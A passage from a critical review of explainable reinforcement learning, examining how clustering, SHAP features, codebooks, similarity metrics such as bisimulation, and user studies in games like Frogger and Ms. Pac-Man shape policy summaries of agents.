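The five Breakout clusters were also a choice. To decide how many clusters to use, Sequeira and Gervasio calculated the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well each trace fits its cluster:

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Here $a$ is the average distance from a trace to the others in its cluster, and $b$ is the average distance to the traces in the nearest other cluster. If $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the coefficient is 0.75. The average coefficient over all traces was highest with 14 clusters, but they showed five, which they considered the best balance between the number of clusters and their sizes.

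Their algorithm starts with every trace in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, so the five clusters are combinations of the 14. Near-identical traces merge first, so the nine extra divisions almost certainly fall within the three clusters whose traces varied, rather than in the two that seem to consist of repeats. One of those three contains 451 traces in which the agent made little progress. A developer might want to know whether they include several kinds of failure, which the version with 14 clusters might have shown.

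The silhouette isn't neutral either. In a cluster of exact copies, $a$ is 0 and every trace gets the maximum coefficient of 1, so the silhouette favours a large number of clusters when the data contain many repeats, whether or not the divisions would interest anybody. Sequeira and Gervasio may have been right to set its result aside, but they did so based on their own judgement of what a reader could use.

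For the StarCraft II agent, Sequeira and colleagues kept the order of events, which the averages used for Breakout discard. They used dynamic time warping, which can match one step of a trace with several steps of another, so fast and slow versions of the same behaviour count as similar. The silhouette score was highest with eight clusters, but one of them contained a single trace, so they used the second-best number, seven. One of the seven had only three traces. Dropping the single-trace cluster makes the results easier to read, but someone looking for rare faults might start with that trace.

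The descriptions of the seven clusters, such as gaining tanks and then wandering around, rely entirely on knowledge of the game. The scores were enough to separate the traces but not to describe them, so the researchers wrote the descriptions after examining the events in the traces.

### What 529 features added in StarCraft II

The researchers then tried to explain why a score rises or falls. Sequeira and Gervasio write that this requires high-level features that people can interpret. The StarCraft II interface supplies maps of the objects at each location, which are too detailed for that purpose, so the researchers used a feature extractor from an earlier project on the same game. It produces 529 numbers describing the units' types and health, the sizes of the forces, their movements relative to the enemy and the orders given to each type of unit.

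They trained a separate model to predict each of the agent's 13 scores from these features. They used XGBoost, which adds small decision trees one after another, each reducing the error left by the previous ones. They trained the models on a random 80% of the time steps and tested them on the rest. The paper puts the training set at about 1.3 million steps. But the earlier paper gives a mean length of 160 steps for the 1,000 traces, or 160,000 steps in total, so the 1.3 million figure is probably ten times too high.

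The researchers say most of the models predicted well, but they don't report the errors. They set aside the models for goal conduciveness and incongruity, which predicted poorly. These two scores depend on several consecutive steps, while the models received the features of only one. The test was also easy because the researchers divided the data by step, not by trace. A model could train on steps 84 and 86 of a trace and be tested on step 85, when the battlefield would have looked almost the same. Good results on such a test don't establish that the models would work on new battles.

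To find out which features mattered, they used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies Shapley values to the predictions of a model. It divides each prediction into the average prediction $\phi_0$ and a contribution $\phi_i$ from each feature:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{529}\phi_i.$$

Suppose a model predicts confidence in using the Banshees, the agent's attack aircraft, from two features: whether they are flying away from the main enemy building, and whether the ground troops are fighting infantry. The average prediction is 0.6. It falls to 0.2 if we know only that the Banshees are flying away, to 0.4 if we know only that the troops are fighting infantry, and to −0.2 if we know both. Learning that the Banshees are flying away therefore lowers the prediction by 0.4 if we learn it first and by 0.6 if we learn it second, so the SHAP value for flying away is the average, −0.5. The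 same calculation gives −0.3 for fighting infantry, and the two values together account for the whole drop of 0.8.

The researchers first looked for general patterns across the test data. The most important features for the value score included the distance to the main enemy building, the health of both armies and whether the agent was attacking that building. During such an attack, value rose as the agent got closer to the building. Value was also higher when the agent's own army was healthy and the enemy's was weak. Anyone who knows the goal of the game would expect these patterns, but it is reassuring that the agent's estimates follow them.

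Sequeira and Gervasio then looked for unusual moments by finding values of each score that lay far outside the middle half of the data. In their example, the agent's confidence in using the Banshees is normally high but falls suddenly at about step 85. The replay shows the Banshees turning away from the main building as the army starts to attack enemy Marauders (a type of infantry), and the SHAP values reflect the same events. Sequeira and Gervasio explain that Banshees usually attack the building alone, but here they had to help the ground troops. They suggest keeping the ground troops out of fights when aircraft are available, or changing the reward function to encourage this.

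In this example, the generic score was useful because it located that moment without anyone having to watch 1,000 battles. But explaining what was happening required the task features, the replay, and the knowledge that Banshees are safe from the building's defenders.

Even with 529 features, the explanation may be wrong about the cause. SHAP explains the predictions of the XGBoost model, and the agent's network may work differently. Some of the features also describe the agent's own orders. If the agent is unsure what to do and sends the Banshees somewhere unusual, the model can use that order to predict low confidence, even though the uncertainty caused the order. To confirm a cause, someone would have to change the situation, for example by removing the Marauders, and check whether the agent's confidence recovers.

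The researchers did this analysis only for StarCraft, where they expected the elements of the task to affect the scores most. To repeat it for Breakout, they would need another extractor, with features such as the ball's position and the number of bricks left.

### Settings chosen so that people could read the result

Rishav and colleagues' method turns stretches of behaviour into codes and clusters the codes. It uses no hand-written features, but task knowledge enters through its settings. For MiniGrid, they tried codebooks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries. Reconstruction error was nearly the same for all four, but the larger codebooks left more entries unused, so they chose 16. For the running cheetah, 128 entries gave the best rate of use, and they adopted that size for "challenging environments", including Seaquest. A program could make this choice automatically by counting the entries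 in use.

In the paper, $\lambda$, the weight on the distance between codes, was tuned until people could interpret the clusters (0.4 for MiniGrid, 0.6 for Seaquest and 0.7 for the cheetah). According to the paper, any value might produce clusters that show some form of behaviour. The choice of $\lambda$ can also affect the number of clusters, because the algorithm sets that number by finding the largest gap between the eigenvalues of a matrix that depends on $\lambda$. For MiniGrid, 0.4 was chosen because it gave the most clusters and the most distinct ones.

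Because $\lambda$ was chosen for readability, the readable clusters reported are weak evidence that the method produces readable clusters in general. A stronger test would fix $\lambda$, or an automatic rule for choosing it, before anyone inspects the clusters from a new environment.

Some evidence suggests that codes need this kind of help. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that plays the survival game Crafter and describes each image with codes from a codebook of 512. They used heatmaps to find the part of the image that each code responded to. About 90% were blank. Of the 477 codes with usable heatmaps, only a handful consistently matched something recognisable, such as stone, grass or water. For most of the others, the regions were hardly more alike than regions picked at random.

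These codes describe parts of images rather than stretches of behaviour, and nobody clustered them afterwards, so the result doesn't directly contradict Rishav and colleagues. Eaton and colleagues conclude that dividing a network's representation into discrete codes isn't enough to make it interpretable, and suggest that something must also align the codes with concepts. In Rishav and colleagues' pipeline, the people who adjust $\lambda$ and name the clusters provide some of this alignment.

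### Why there is no neutral measure of similarity

All of these pipelines have to decide which states, clips, traces or codes are alike. Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that a similarity measure can't distinguish anything if it favours no property over any other. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because such a measure makes a duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

The proof is short if every set of objects counts as a property, namely the property of belonging to that set. As Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, sets out, two of $n$ objects share a property whenever a set contains them both. Each of the other $n-2$ objects can be in the set or not, so the number of shared properties is

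$$2^{\,n-2}.$$

This number is the same for every pair. Three cells of the six-cell grid have eight possible properties:

| Property | Corner | Ledge | Nook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ends the run | no | no | no |
| touches the start | yes | no | no |
| has three neighbouring cells | no | yes | no |
| is never visited by the finished agent | no | no | yes |
| lies on the agent's route | yes | yes | no |
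| touches the outer wall on two sides | yes | no | yes |
| touches the lava | no | yes | yes |
| is safe to enter | yes | yes | yes |

The ledge and the nook share two properties, touching the lava and being safe to enter. The ledge and the corner also share two, as do the corner and the nook. If touching the lava counts three times, the ledge and the nook score 4 and the other pairs score 2. If lying on the route counts three times, the ledge and the corner are the most similar pair. The cells are the same in both cases, so the most similar pair changes only because of the weights.

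A programmer who lists only some properties is still weighting all of them, because leaving a property off the list gives it a weight of zero. For example, the four features in Frogger give weight to a nearby car but none to the level of the game.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Ben Blumson tries to avoid the conclusion that all objects are equally similar. He considers theories on which only some descriptions correspond to real properties. One influential theory admits combinations such as "red and square" but not "red or square" or "not red". Blumson argues that it leaves each object with at most one property, so that different objects have nothing in common and are again all equally similar. His own solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are. In an explanation of an agent, importance depends on what the reader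 wants to know, which a generic pipeline was supposed to avoid specifying.

But weights don't have to come from a person. Imafuku treats each property as a computer program that picks out the objects with that property, and gives a program of length $|p|$ the weight $e^{-\beta |p|}$. When $\beta$ is 0, all properties count equally and the theorem applies. As $\beta$ increases, properties with short programs dominate. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. "In the top row" is short in a language that has coordinates, and "touches the lava" is short in one that has a word for lava. A property with a short program may also be unimportant, while lava matters to the agent however long its program is.

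Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, connects the theorem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations can't show which word to use for predictions. Similarly, as long as the lava stays where it is, runs through the grid can't show whether the agent "keeps off the lava" or "keeps off the middle cell of the bottom row".

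### Similarity from rewards and dynamics

The best reply is that reinforcement learning already has a way to weight features. On this view, two states are alike if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. The colour of a wall then has no weight unless it affects the rewards or the states that follow.

The idea comes from bisimulation, which computer scientists developed in the early 1980s to decide when two systems behave identically. In its strict form, two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states. The slightest difference in a probability breaks the equivalence. As *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) recounts, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup therefore replaced it with a distance in 2004. A common version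 is

$$d(s,t)=\max_{a\in A}\Bigl(\lvert R(s,a)-R(t,a)\rvert+\gamma\,W_d\bigl(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid t,a)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, which *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains as the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. Movement is measured as the amount of probability moved times the distance $d$ between the states. Because $d$ is defined in terms of itself, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) puts a separate constant in front of each term, so someone still has to decide how much immediate rewards matter relative to what follows. Using 1 and $\gamma$ is useful because the best achievable values of two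 states then never differ by more than the distance between them.

This distance answers the ugly duckling theorem, since nobody has to list properties, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV could use it to choose varied clips. But it gives an odd result on the grid. Every move there is deterministic, so the Wasserstein distance is just the distance between the two next states. Going up from the ledge, the agent bumps into the wall and earns 0, while going up from the nook, it enters the goal and earns 1. The rewards differ by 1, and the distance between the ledge and the end of a run is also 1, so the total is $1+0.9\times 1=1.9$, and no other action gives a larger total.

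| Pair | Comparing the same action | Matching each action with the closest one | Comparing only the finished agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ledge and nook | 1.90 | 1.63 | 0 |
| ledge and corner | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| corner and nook | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.90 |

Under the standard definition, the corner and the nook are the most similar pair, although the corner is safe and the nook touches the lava. The ledge and the nook both have the lava on one side and the goal on another, but in different directions, and the formula compares "up" only with "up". Matching each action with the closest action in the other cell instead pairs going down from the ledge with going left from the nook. This makes the ledge and the nook the most similar pair, as a person worried about accidents would expect.

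The last column uses a version from *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* that considers only what a particular agent does. The column assumes that the finished agent would go up from the nook. The ledge and the nook are then at distance 0, because the agent steps into the goal from either one. A cell beside the goal with no lava nearby would also be at distance 0 from the ledge. This distance describes the agent's behaviour well but ignores the dangers it avoids. Choosing between the three versions requires deciding what the explanation is for, so using the metric still takes some of the judgement it was meant to replace.

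Using rewards also brings in their designer's judgement. If a delivery robot loses no reward for startling people, and people don't affect its movements, a corridor with a person in it and an empty one are at distance 0. Rewards for partial progress can also change the distances. Two cells that lead to the same places for the same rewards are at distance 0, but if the designer gives one of them a potential of 1.5, their distance becomes 1.5. The best actions stay the same, so the added distance doesn't reflect any difference in how a well-trained agent should behave.

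Calculating state similarity exactly takes a lot of computation. For Frogger's 1,296 possible states, a program would have to compare 839,160 pairs for each of four actions, or almost 3.4 million comparisons per round. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* reduces this work for environments without randomness. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explores approximations through optimisation and sampling, and *MICo* (2021) develops a related distance that a program can estimate from samples. These methods are more practical, but when an agent sees images, an approximate distance depends on what a network has learned, so it can miss distinctions for the same reasons other learned features do.

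The original bisimulation metric compares states within one environment. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends it to states in different environments, and *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) continues that work. Both assume a finite number of states and actions and compare the outcomes of taking the same action in each environment. This suits two warehouses with the same robot. To compare Frogger with Breakout, someone would first have to decide which frog movement corresponds to launching the ball, and how many points in one game are worth a point in the other.

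Even a perfect metric would not provide the words, since all the distances would be the same if the lava were an overdose.

### Cheap choices and decisive ones

Every experiment needs settings, so it would be unreasonable to reject a pipeline just because it contains some task knowledge. It is more useful to ask how much work each choice takes and how much the explanation would change if someone chose differently. The two answers can be very different, as the choices above illustrate.

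| Choice | Work for each new task | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Four-feature state in Frogger | design and tuning | which situations count as the same |
| Game score as the distance between clips | one line of code | which clips viewers see together |
| Five clusters in Breakout instead of 14 | one number | which failures appear separately |
| 529 features in StarCraft II | a feature extractor | which causes an explanation can mention |
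| Codebook size | a few training runs | how finely the codes can divide behaviour |
| $\lambda$ | several runs and a person to inspect them | which codes form one behaviour |

Codebook size is probably the least troublesome, because a program can choose it by a fixed rule. However, Rishav and colleagues report that it hardly affected the reconstruction error in MiniGrid, but not whether the clusters stayed the same. Clip length and a paragraph of game rules in a prompt are also easy to supply, although a prompt that asks about keys and doors will tend to produce a summary about them.

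The 529 features and SySLLM's captioner take a lot of work and largely determine the explanation, but they are easy to notice. A reader can inspect the list of features and object that something is missing. Choices that take a minute to make but change the whole explanation, such as using the game score as a distance or showing five clusters, are the most likely to mislead. They look like technical settings, so a reader may think the data alone produced the result.

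Researchers can test for this while keeping their preferred settings. They could select the Frogger clips again using the frog's position on the board, publish the Breakout clusters at both 5 and 14, and report which MiniGrid behaviours remain when $\lambda$ changes from 0.4 to 0.7. A behaviour that appears under every reasonable setting is more likely to belong to the agent. If it appears under only one, researchers should name that setting and explain why they chose it.

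## What people learn from generic summaries, and whether it holds across tasks

Settings such as the number of clusters change what people see. Whether this matters depends on what people conclude about the agent, so researchers have to ask them questions and check the answers. Sequeira and Gervasio did this in detail with their three Frogger agents.

### Three Frogger agents and eleven kinds of summary

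Each agent had different weaknesses, as 2,000 test games per agent confirmed. A game ended after three lost lives or 300 steps.

| | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |

The high-vision agent reacted to distant cars and was so cautious on the road that it usually ran out of moves. The fear-water agent, which lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, never jumped onto a log.

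Sequeira and Gervasio compared 11 kinds of summary. Six kinds had four clips each, chosen by a different criterion for each kind, such as the states the agent visited most often or those where its choice was least predictable. Three had two clips from each end of a scale. One had a clip for each of the six criteria, and the last was a single longer clip that ran from a difficult situation to a favourable one. Most clips lasted about five seconds.

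Eighty-two people took part online, and five were excluded because they had failed most of a quiz about the game or finished in under six minutes. Each of the remaining 77 saw only six of the kinds of summary, so each kind had 36 to 50 viewers. The summaries of the three agents appeared side by side. Viewers believed they were watching human players, with different players each time.

For each agent, viewers chose the regions of the board where it normally spent more time and the regions where it needed more practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio compared these answers with the agent's time in each region, its deaths there, its mean level and its mean number of lives lost.

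For the questions about regions, they turned the answers and the measurements into two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, over the four regions (river, middle grass, road and bottom grass). They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that all of an agent's probability is on the road. If the viewers' probability is also all on the road, the divergence is 0. If they split it equally between the road and the river, it is 0.31.

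| Clips in the summary | Time: optimised | Time: high-vision | Time: fear-water | Practice: optimised | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| value maxima | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| value minima | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| certain | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| uncertain | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
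| frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| infrequent | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| maxima and minima | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| certain and uncertain | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| frequent and infrequent | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| one of each | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

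Clips of infrequent states gave viewers an accurate picture of where the optimised agent spent its time (0.05) but a very poor one for the high-vision agent (0.77). Clips of uncertain states did the reverse (0.37 for the optimised agent and 0.04 for the high-vision agent), probably because the high-vision agent spent much of its time hesitating, which such clips would show. A developer who didn't yet know an agent's weakness couldn't tell which summary to trust.

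The best summary also depends on the question. Averaged over the three agents, the mixture of certain and uncertain states has the lowest divergence for time (0.15) but the second highest for practice (0.44). The mixture of frequent and infrequent states has the lowest divergence for practice (0.16). Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments can mislead people, and warn that a summary with one clip of each type may confuse them. Their figures only partly support the second claim, since that summary has the second-lowest divergence for time (0.17).

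Small differences in the table mean little, because about 42 people saw each kind of summary and the softmax that Sequeira and Gervasio used to produce probabilities can magnify small errors. If the softmax's inputs are shares between 0 and 1, the divergence can't exceed 0.16, however wrong the viewers are. The published values go up to 0.80, so the inputs must have been on a larger scale, perhaps percentages. With percentages, suppose an agent spends 45% of its time on the road and 40% on the river, while 60% of viewers choose the road, 65% the river and far fewer the grass. The divergence would be about 0.94, although the viewers were nearly right.

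The practice scores for the fear-water agent have a different problem. Sequeira and Gervasio write that the agent struggles most with jumping onto logs at the river. But they measured the need for practice by deaths in each region, and the agent never entered the river, so it never died there. A viewer who correctly answered "river" therefore increased the divergence.

### A distance of 0.99 whatever people answered

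Sequeira and Gervasio used the Hellinger distance, which also runs from 0 to 1, for the ratings of overall ability. The distance between the fear-water agent's perceived and actual level was 0.99 with all 11 kinds of summary. Taken at face value, this means none of the summaries conveyed that the agent never got past the first level.

The formula itself is a better explanation. Sequeira and Gervasio rescaled the ratings and the levels to run from 0 to 1 and modelled each as a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For two such distributions,

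$$H^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\Bigr).$$

The fear-water agent finished every game on level 1, so the standard deviation of its levels was 0. As one standard deviation approaches 0 while the other stays the same, the square root approaches 0 and the distance approaches 1, whatever the means are. For example, if the viewers' mean rating is exactly right, their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the program represents the agent's standard deviation as 0.00005 instead of 0, the distance is 0.99. The agent also lost all three lives in every game, so the ratings of whether it needed help gave distances of 0.98 or 0.99 for the same reason.

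Rescaling may add a smaller distortion. It puts the fear-water agent at 0 for level, while a viewer who chose "disagree" instead of "strongly disagree" would be at 0.25. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the side-by-side presentation also affected the ratings, because viewers could judge each player against the other two. Either effect could shift the mean rating, but they seem unlikely to give the same distance for 11 different summaries.

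The kind of summary affected ratings of this agent less than ratings of the other two (effect size 0.07, compared with 0.32 to 0.40). Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the agent's limited behaviour, since an agent that does little produces similar clips whatever the selection criterion.

Because of the side-by-side design, they also compared the relative positions of the three agents, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between viewers' mean ratings and the agents' mean results. This comparison uses only means, so the missing spread does not affect it.

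| Clips in the summary | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|
| frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| value minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| one of each | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Frequent states let viewers judge the agents' relative levels almost perfectly but misled them about which agents needed help, while infrequent states had the opposite effect. A summary with two clips of each worked well for both questions, which is the study's best evidence for mixing criteria. The single sequence also did well, although it was only one clip.

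Viewers' confidence did not differ significantly among the 11 kinds of summary, even though the accuracy of their answers varied widely.

In the simpler Pac-Man study by Amir and Amir, people chose the better of two agents more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips. If 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, for example, the odds ratio of 2.4 would mean 78% with HIGHLIGHTS. The Frogger study had no random clips for comparison, so it can show that some criteria worked better than others, but not that any worked better than random selection. The Pac-Man result is clearer, but we learn less from it about what people understood, because choosing the better agent is easier than locating an agent's weaknesses.

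### Readers who copy and readers who infer a goal

A summary shows only a few states, so people have to work out what the agent would do elsewhere. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied two ways of doing this. In imitation learning, people expect the agent to do what it did in similar states. In inverse reinforcement learning, they infer what the agent is trying to achieve and then work out how it would act to achieve that.

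Suppose a summary of the six-cell grid shows the agent going right both in the corner and on the ledge. A reader who imitates these moves will probably predict "right" at the start too, which leads into the lava. But a reader who infers that the agent is heading for the goal, and knows that lava ends the run, will predict "up".

Lage and colleagues chose summaries to suit one type of reader or the other. If $M$ is a model of the reader, $T$ is a summary of $k$ states with their actions, and $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that the reader reconstructs from it, the best summary is

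$$\max_{T:\,|T|=k}\rho\bigl(\hat\pi(T,M),\pi^*\bigr),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's actual policy and $\rho$ measures how similar the two policies are. HIGHLIGHTS, by contrast, has no model of the reader.

The researchers first tested the summaries on programs, which used either imitation or goal inference to predict the agent's remaining actions. The tests covered three environments: a gridworld with coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man and a simulator of HIV treatment. Imitation was more accurate in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, and goal inference was more accurate in the gridworld. Programs usually predicted better when the summary had been chosen for the method they used. From a gridworld summary chosen for goal inference, a program that inferred goals predicted 91% of the remaining actions correctly, while one that imitated predicted 24%.

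Lage and colleagues then showed summaries to 147 people in two of these environments. Each person saw one summary in one environment and predicted nine further actions. In the HIV treatment environment, they disguised the names of the disease, drugs and blood measurements.

| | HIV treatment | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy with a summary chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
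| Accuracy with a summary chosen for goal inference | 33% | 37% |
| People who described imitating | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inferring a goal | one person | 27% |

In the HIV simulator, people with the imitation summary got about four of the nine predictions right, compared with three for people with the other summary. In the gridworld, there was no significant difference between the summaries. Testing only in the HIV simulator might therefore have led someone to recommend the imitation summary for general use.

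In the gridworld, how people used a summary mattered more than which summary they saw. The 20 people who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitating. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it navigated only by tile colour.

Lage and colleagues suggest that people imitate when they don't know a task well. The study can't confirm this because the environments also differed in other ways. People saw the whole map of the gridworld but only separate bar charts of the patients' blood measurements, and the gridworld summary had 24 states, while the patient summary had 12. The researchers also used only one summary of each type per environment and the same nine test states for everyone, so the result may partly depend on those examples.

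The simulations needed task-specific choices too. In the gridworld, Lage and colleagues gave the imitating program information about neighbouring tiles, because the colour of a single tile does not show which direction to take. Their formula for choosing a summary applies to any environment, but for each one somebody still has to decide how readers will reason and which states they will consider similar. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) continues this work with a probabilistic method of choosing demonstrations for a user.

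### What people prefer and what they can identify

SySLLM uses a language model to write its summaries, so the reader has less to work out. *From Actions to Words* compares these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people (after eight exclusions), all of whom judged agents in MiniGrid's Unlock environment.

The first task measured preferences. People watched an agent for two minutes, then rated a text summary and a video summary of its behaviour. The text got higher ratings on all eight questions, and 75.5% of people considered it the better summary. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference, the mean rating was 5.97, in favour of the text.

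The second task measured whether people could use a summary to identify an agent. Each person received either text or video summaries and had to match each summary to one of three 20-second videos of different agents, once each for the goal-directed, random and short-sighted agents. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent.

In the first version of the paper, Admoni and colleagues state that people identified agents equally well or better with SySLLM, but the data don't establish this. The odds ratios between the two groups were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither type of summary had a consistent advantage. An odds ratio of 0.58 could mean that 70% of one group and 80% of the other answered correctly, and a study with about a hundred people per group can easily miss a difference of that size.

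People who read the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent, but not significantly more accurate. Several liked that the text explained why the agent behaved as it did, which may be why text is so persuasive. One person said they had identified the "strategies and code that the agent is using", but the language model never saw the agent's code and could only infer the agent's reasons from the log. The order of the tasks may also have favoured the text, since people who had just watched a two-minute video would learn little from more clips of the same agent.

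### Questions with a right answer

Ratings can't show whether an explanation is useful, so in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring what people can do with it. They describe several tests for people who debug agents and people who work alongside them.

| What people have to do | Advantage | Drawback |
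|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | easy to check | reveals little about long-term strategy |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | still works if the environment varies | researchers have to train an agent for each goal |
| Predict the next sub-goal | suits long tasks | no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Find a change to the state that would change the action | easy to check | finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
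| Complete a task with the agent | easy to measure | people may succeed without the explanation |
| Answer quickly | easy to measure | very noisy |

Each test also limits what an explanation may contain. To avoid giving away the answer, an explanation can't mention the next action in the first test or state the goal in the second. SySLLM's summaries would be hard to evaluate with the second test because they often state what the agent is trying to do.

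*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "objective" for evaluation without human feedback, for example from an agent's actions and rewards, while Gyevnar and Towers use it for evaluation based on observable human behaviour. A method can do well by the survey's definition even if nobody understands its output.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation, because people may do better than chance by relying on what they already believe. They also say that the lack of standard benchmarks makes results harder to compare. Amir and colleagues had already proposed testbeds for policy summaries in 2019.

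Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) applied the goal test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving, while the fourth lost reward for every step it stayed alive. A hundred people saw moments of play, each with an explanation, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation.

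| Explanation | Correct | Mean rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Text stating its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video led to accuracy above chance (25%) for all four goals. This favours showing people behaviour, as HIGHLIGHTS does, although the video came from a situation similar to the one in the question and did not summarise the whole policy. People felt they understood the text about the next action almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with the text was little better than chance. When they were "very confident" after reading it, they were right only 21% of the time.

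The results for individual goals show why comparing accuracy with chance may not be enough. With the text about the next action, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But "survive" was also the answer they chose most often, in 144 of 400 cases. Someone who always gave that answer would be right every time about the surviving agent without learning anything from the explanation. With the chart of expected rewards, people did best at identifying the agent that tried to die (50.5%), probably because only that agent expected negative rewards, so they could recognise it from a minus sign without understanding its strategy.

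Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that four questions per explanation provide little data about each person. But they point out that two earlier evaluations, which also used agents trained on different rewards, similarly found that people performed poorly but were confident. One of these tested HIGHLIGHTS clips in both Pac-Man and a highway simulator.

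### How much of the evidence comes from single games

User studies are still uncommon in this field. An earlier survey that Towers and colleagues cite found them in 16 of 74 papers, almost the same proportion as in Saulières's survey. Even fewer studies repeat a test in another environment.

| Study | Environment | People | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | Pac-Man | 40 and 48 | choose the better agent |
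| Huang and colleagues, main study | simulated highway | 60 | decide whether to take control |
| Sequeira and Gervasio | Frogger | 77 | judge strengths and weaknesses |
| Lage and colleagues | gridworld, HIV treatment | 147 | predict actions |
| *From Actions to Words* | MiniGrid Unlock | 192 | state a preference, match summaries to agents |
| Towers and colleagues | Ms. Pac-Man | 100 | identify the goal |

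Three of the six studies used arcade games. Five used only one environment, and in the sixth, which used two, each participant saw only one. We can't compare environments by combining the other five studies because their participants did different tasks. For example, HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose the better agent in Pac-Man, and its diverse variant helped them identify agents in Unlock. These results suggest that HIGHLIGHTS is useful in both environments, but we can't tell in which it works better.

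Critical states have somewhat broader support. Sequeira and Gervasio report that, in a study by Huang and colleagues using the game Pong, seeing critical states also led to an appropriate level of trust. The questions about trust and taking control were like those in the highway study.

Researchers often test whether a method works technically in several environments, but such tests don't measure whether people benefit. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents summaries of how a team of agents cooperates and in what order it does its tasks. The paper demonstrates that its methods can produce these summaries in three environments, and its user study found that explanations improved people's performance. The demonstrations don't show that people would learn equally much from the summaries in all three environments.

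A direct test of whether a summary method carries over would need the same question in at least two environments, with a group in each that received no explanation. Accuracy would also need adjusting for guessing. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy from guessing, a simple adjustment is

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

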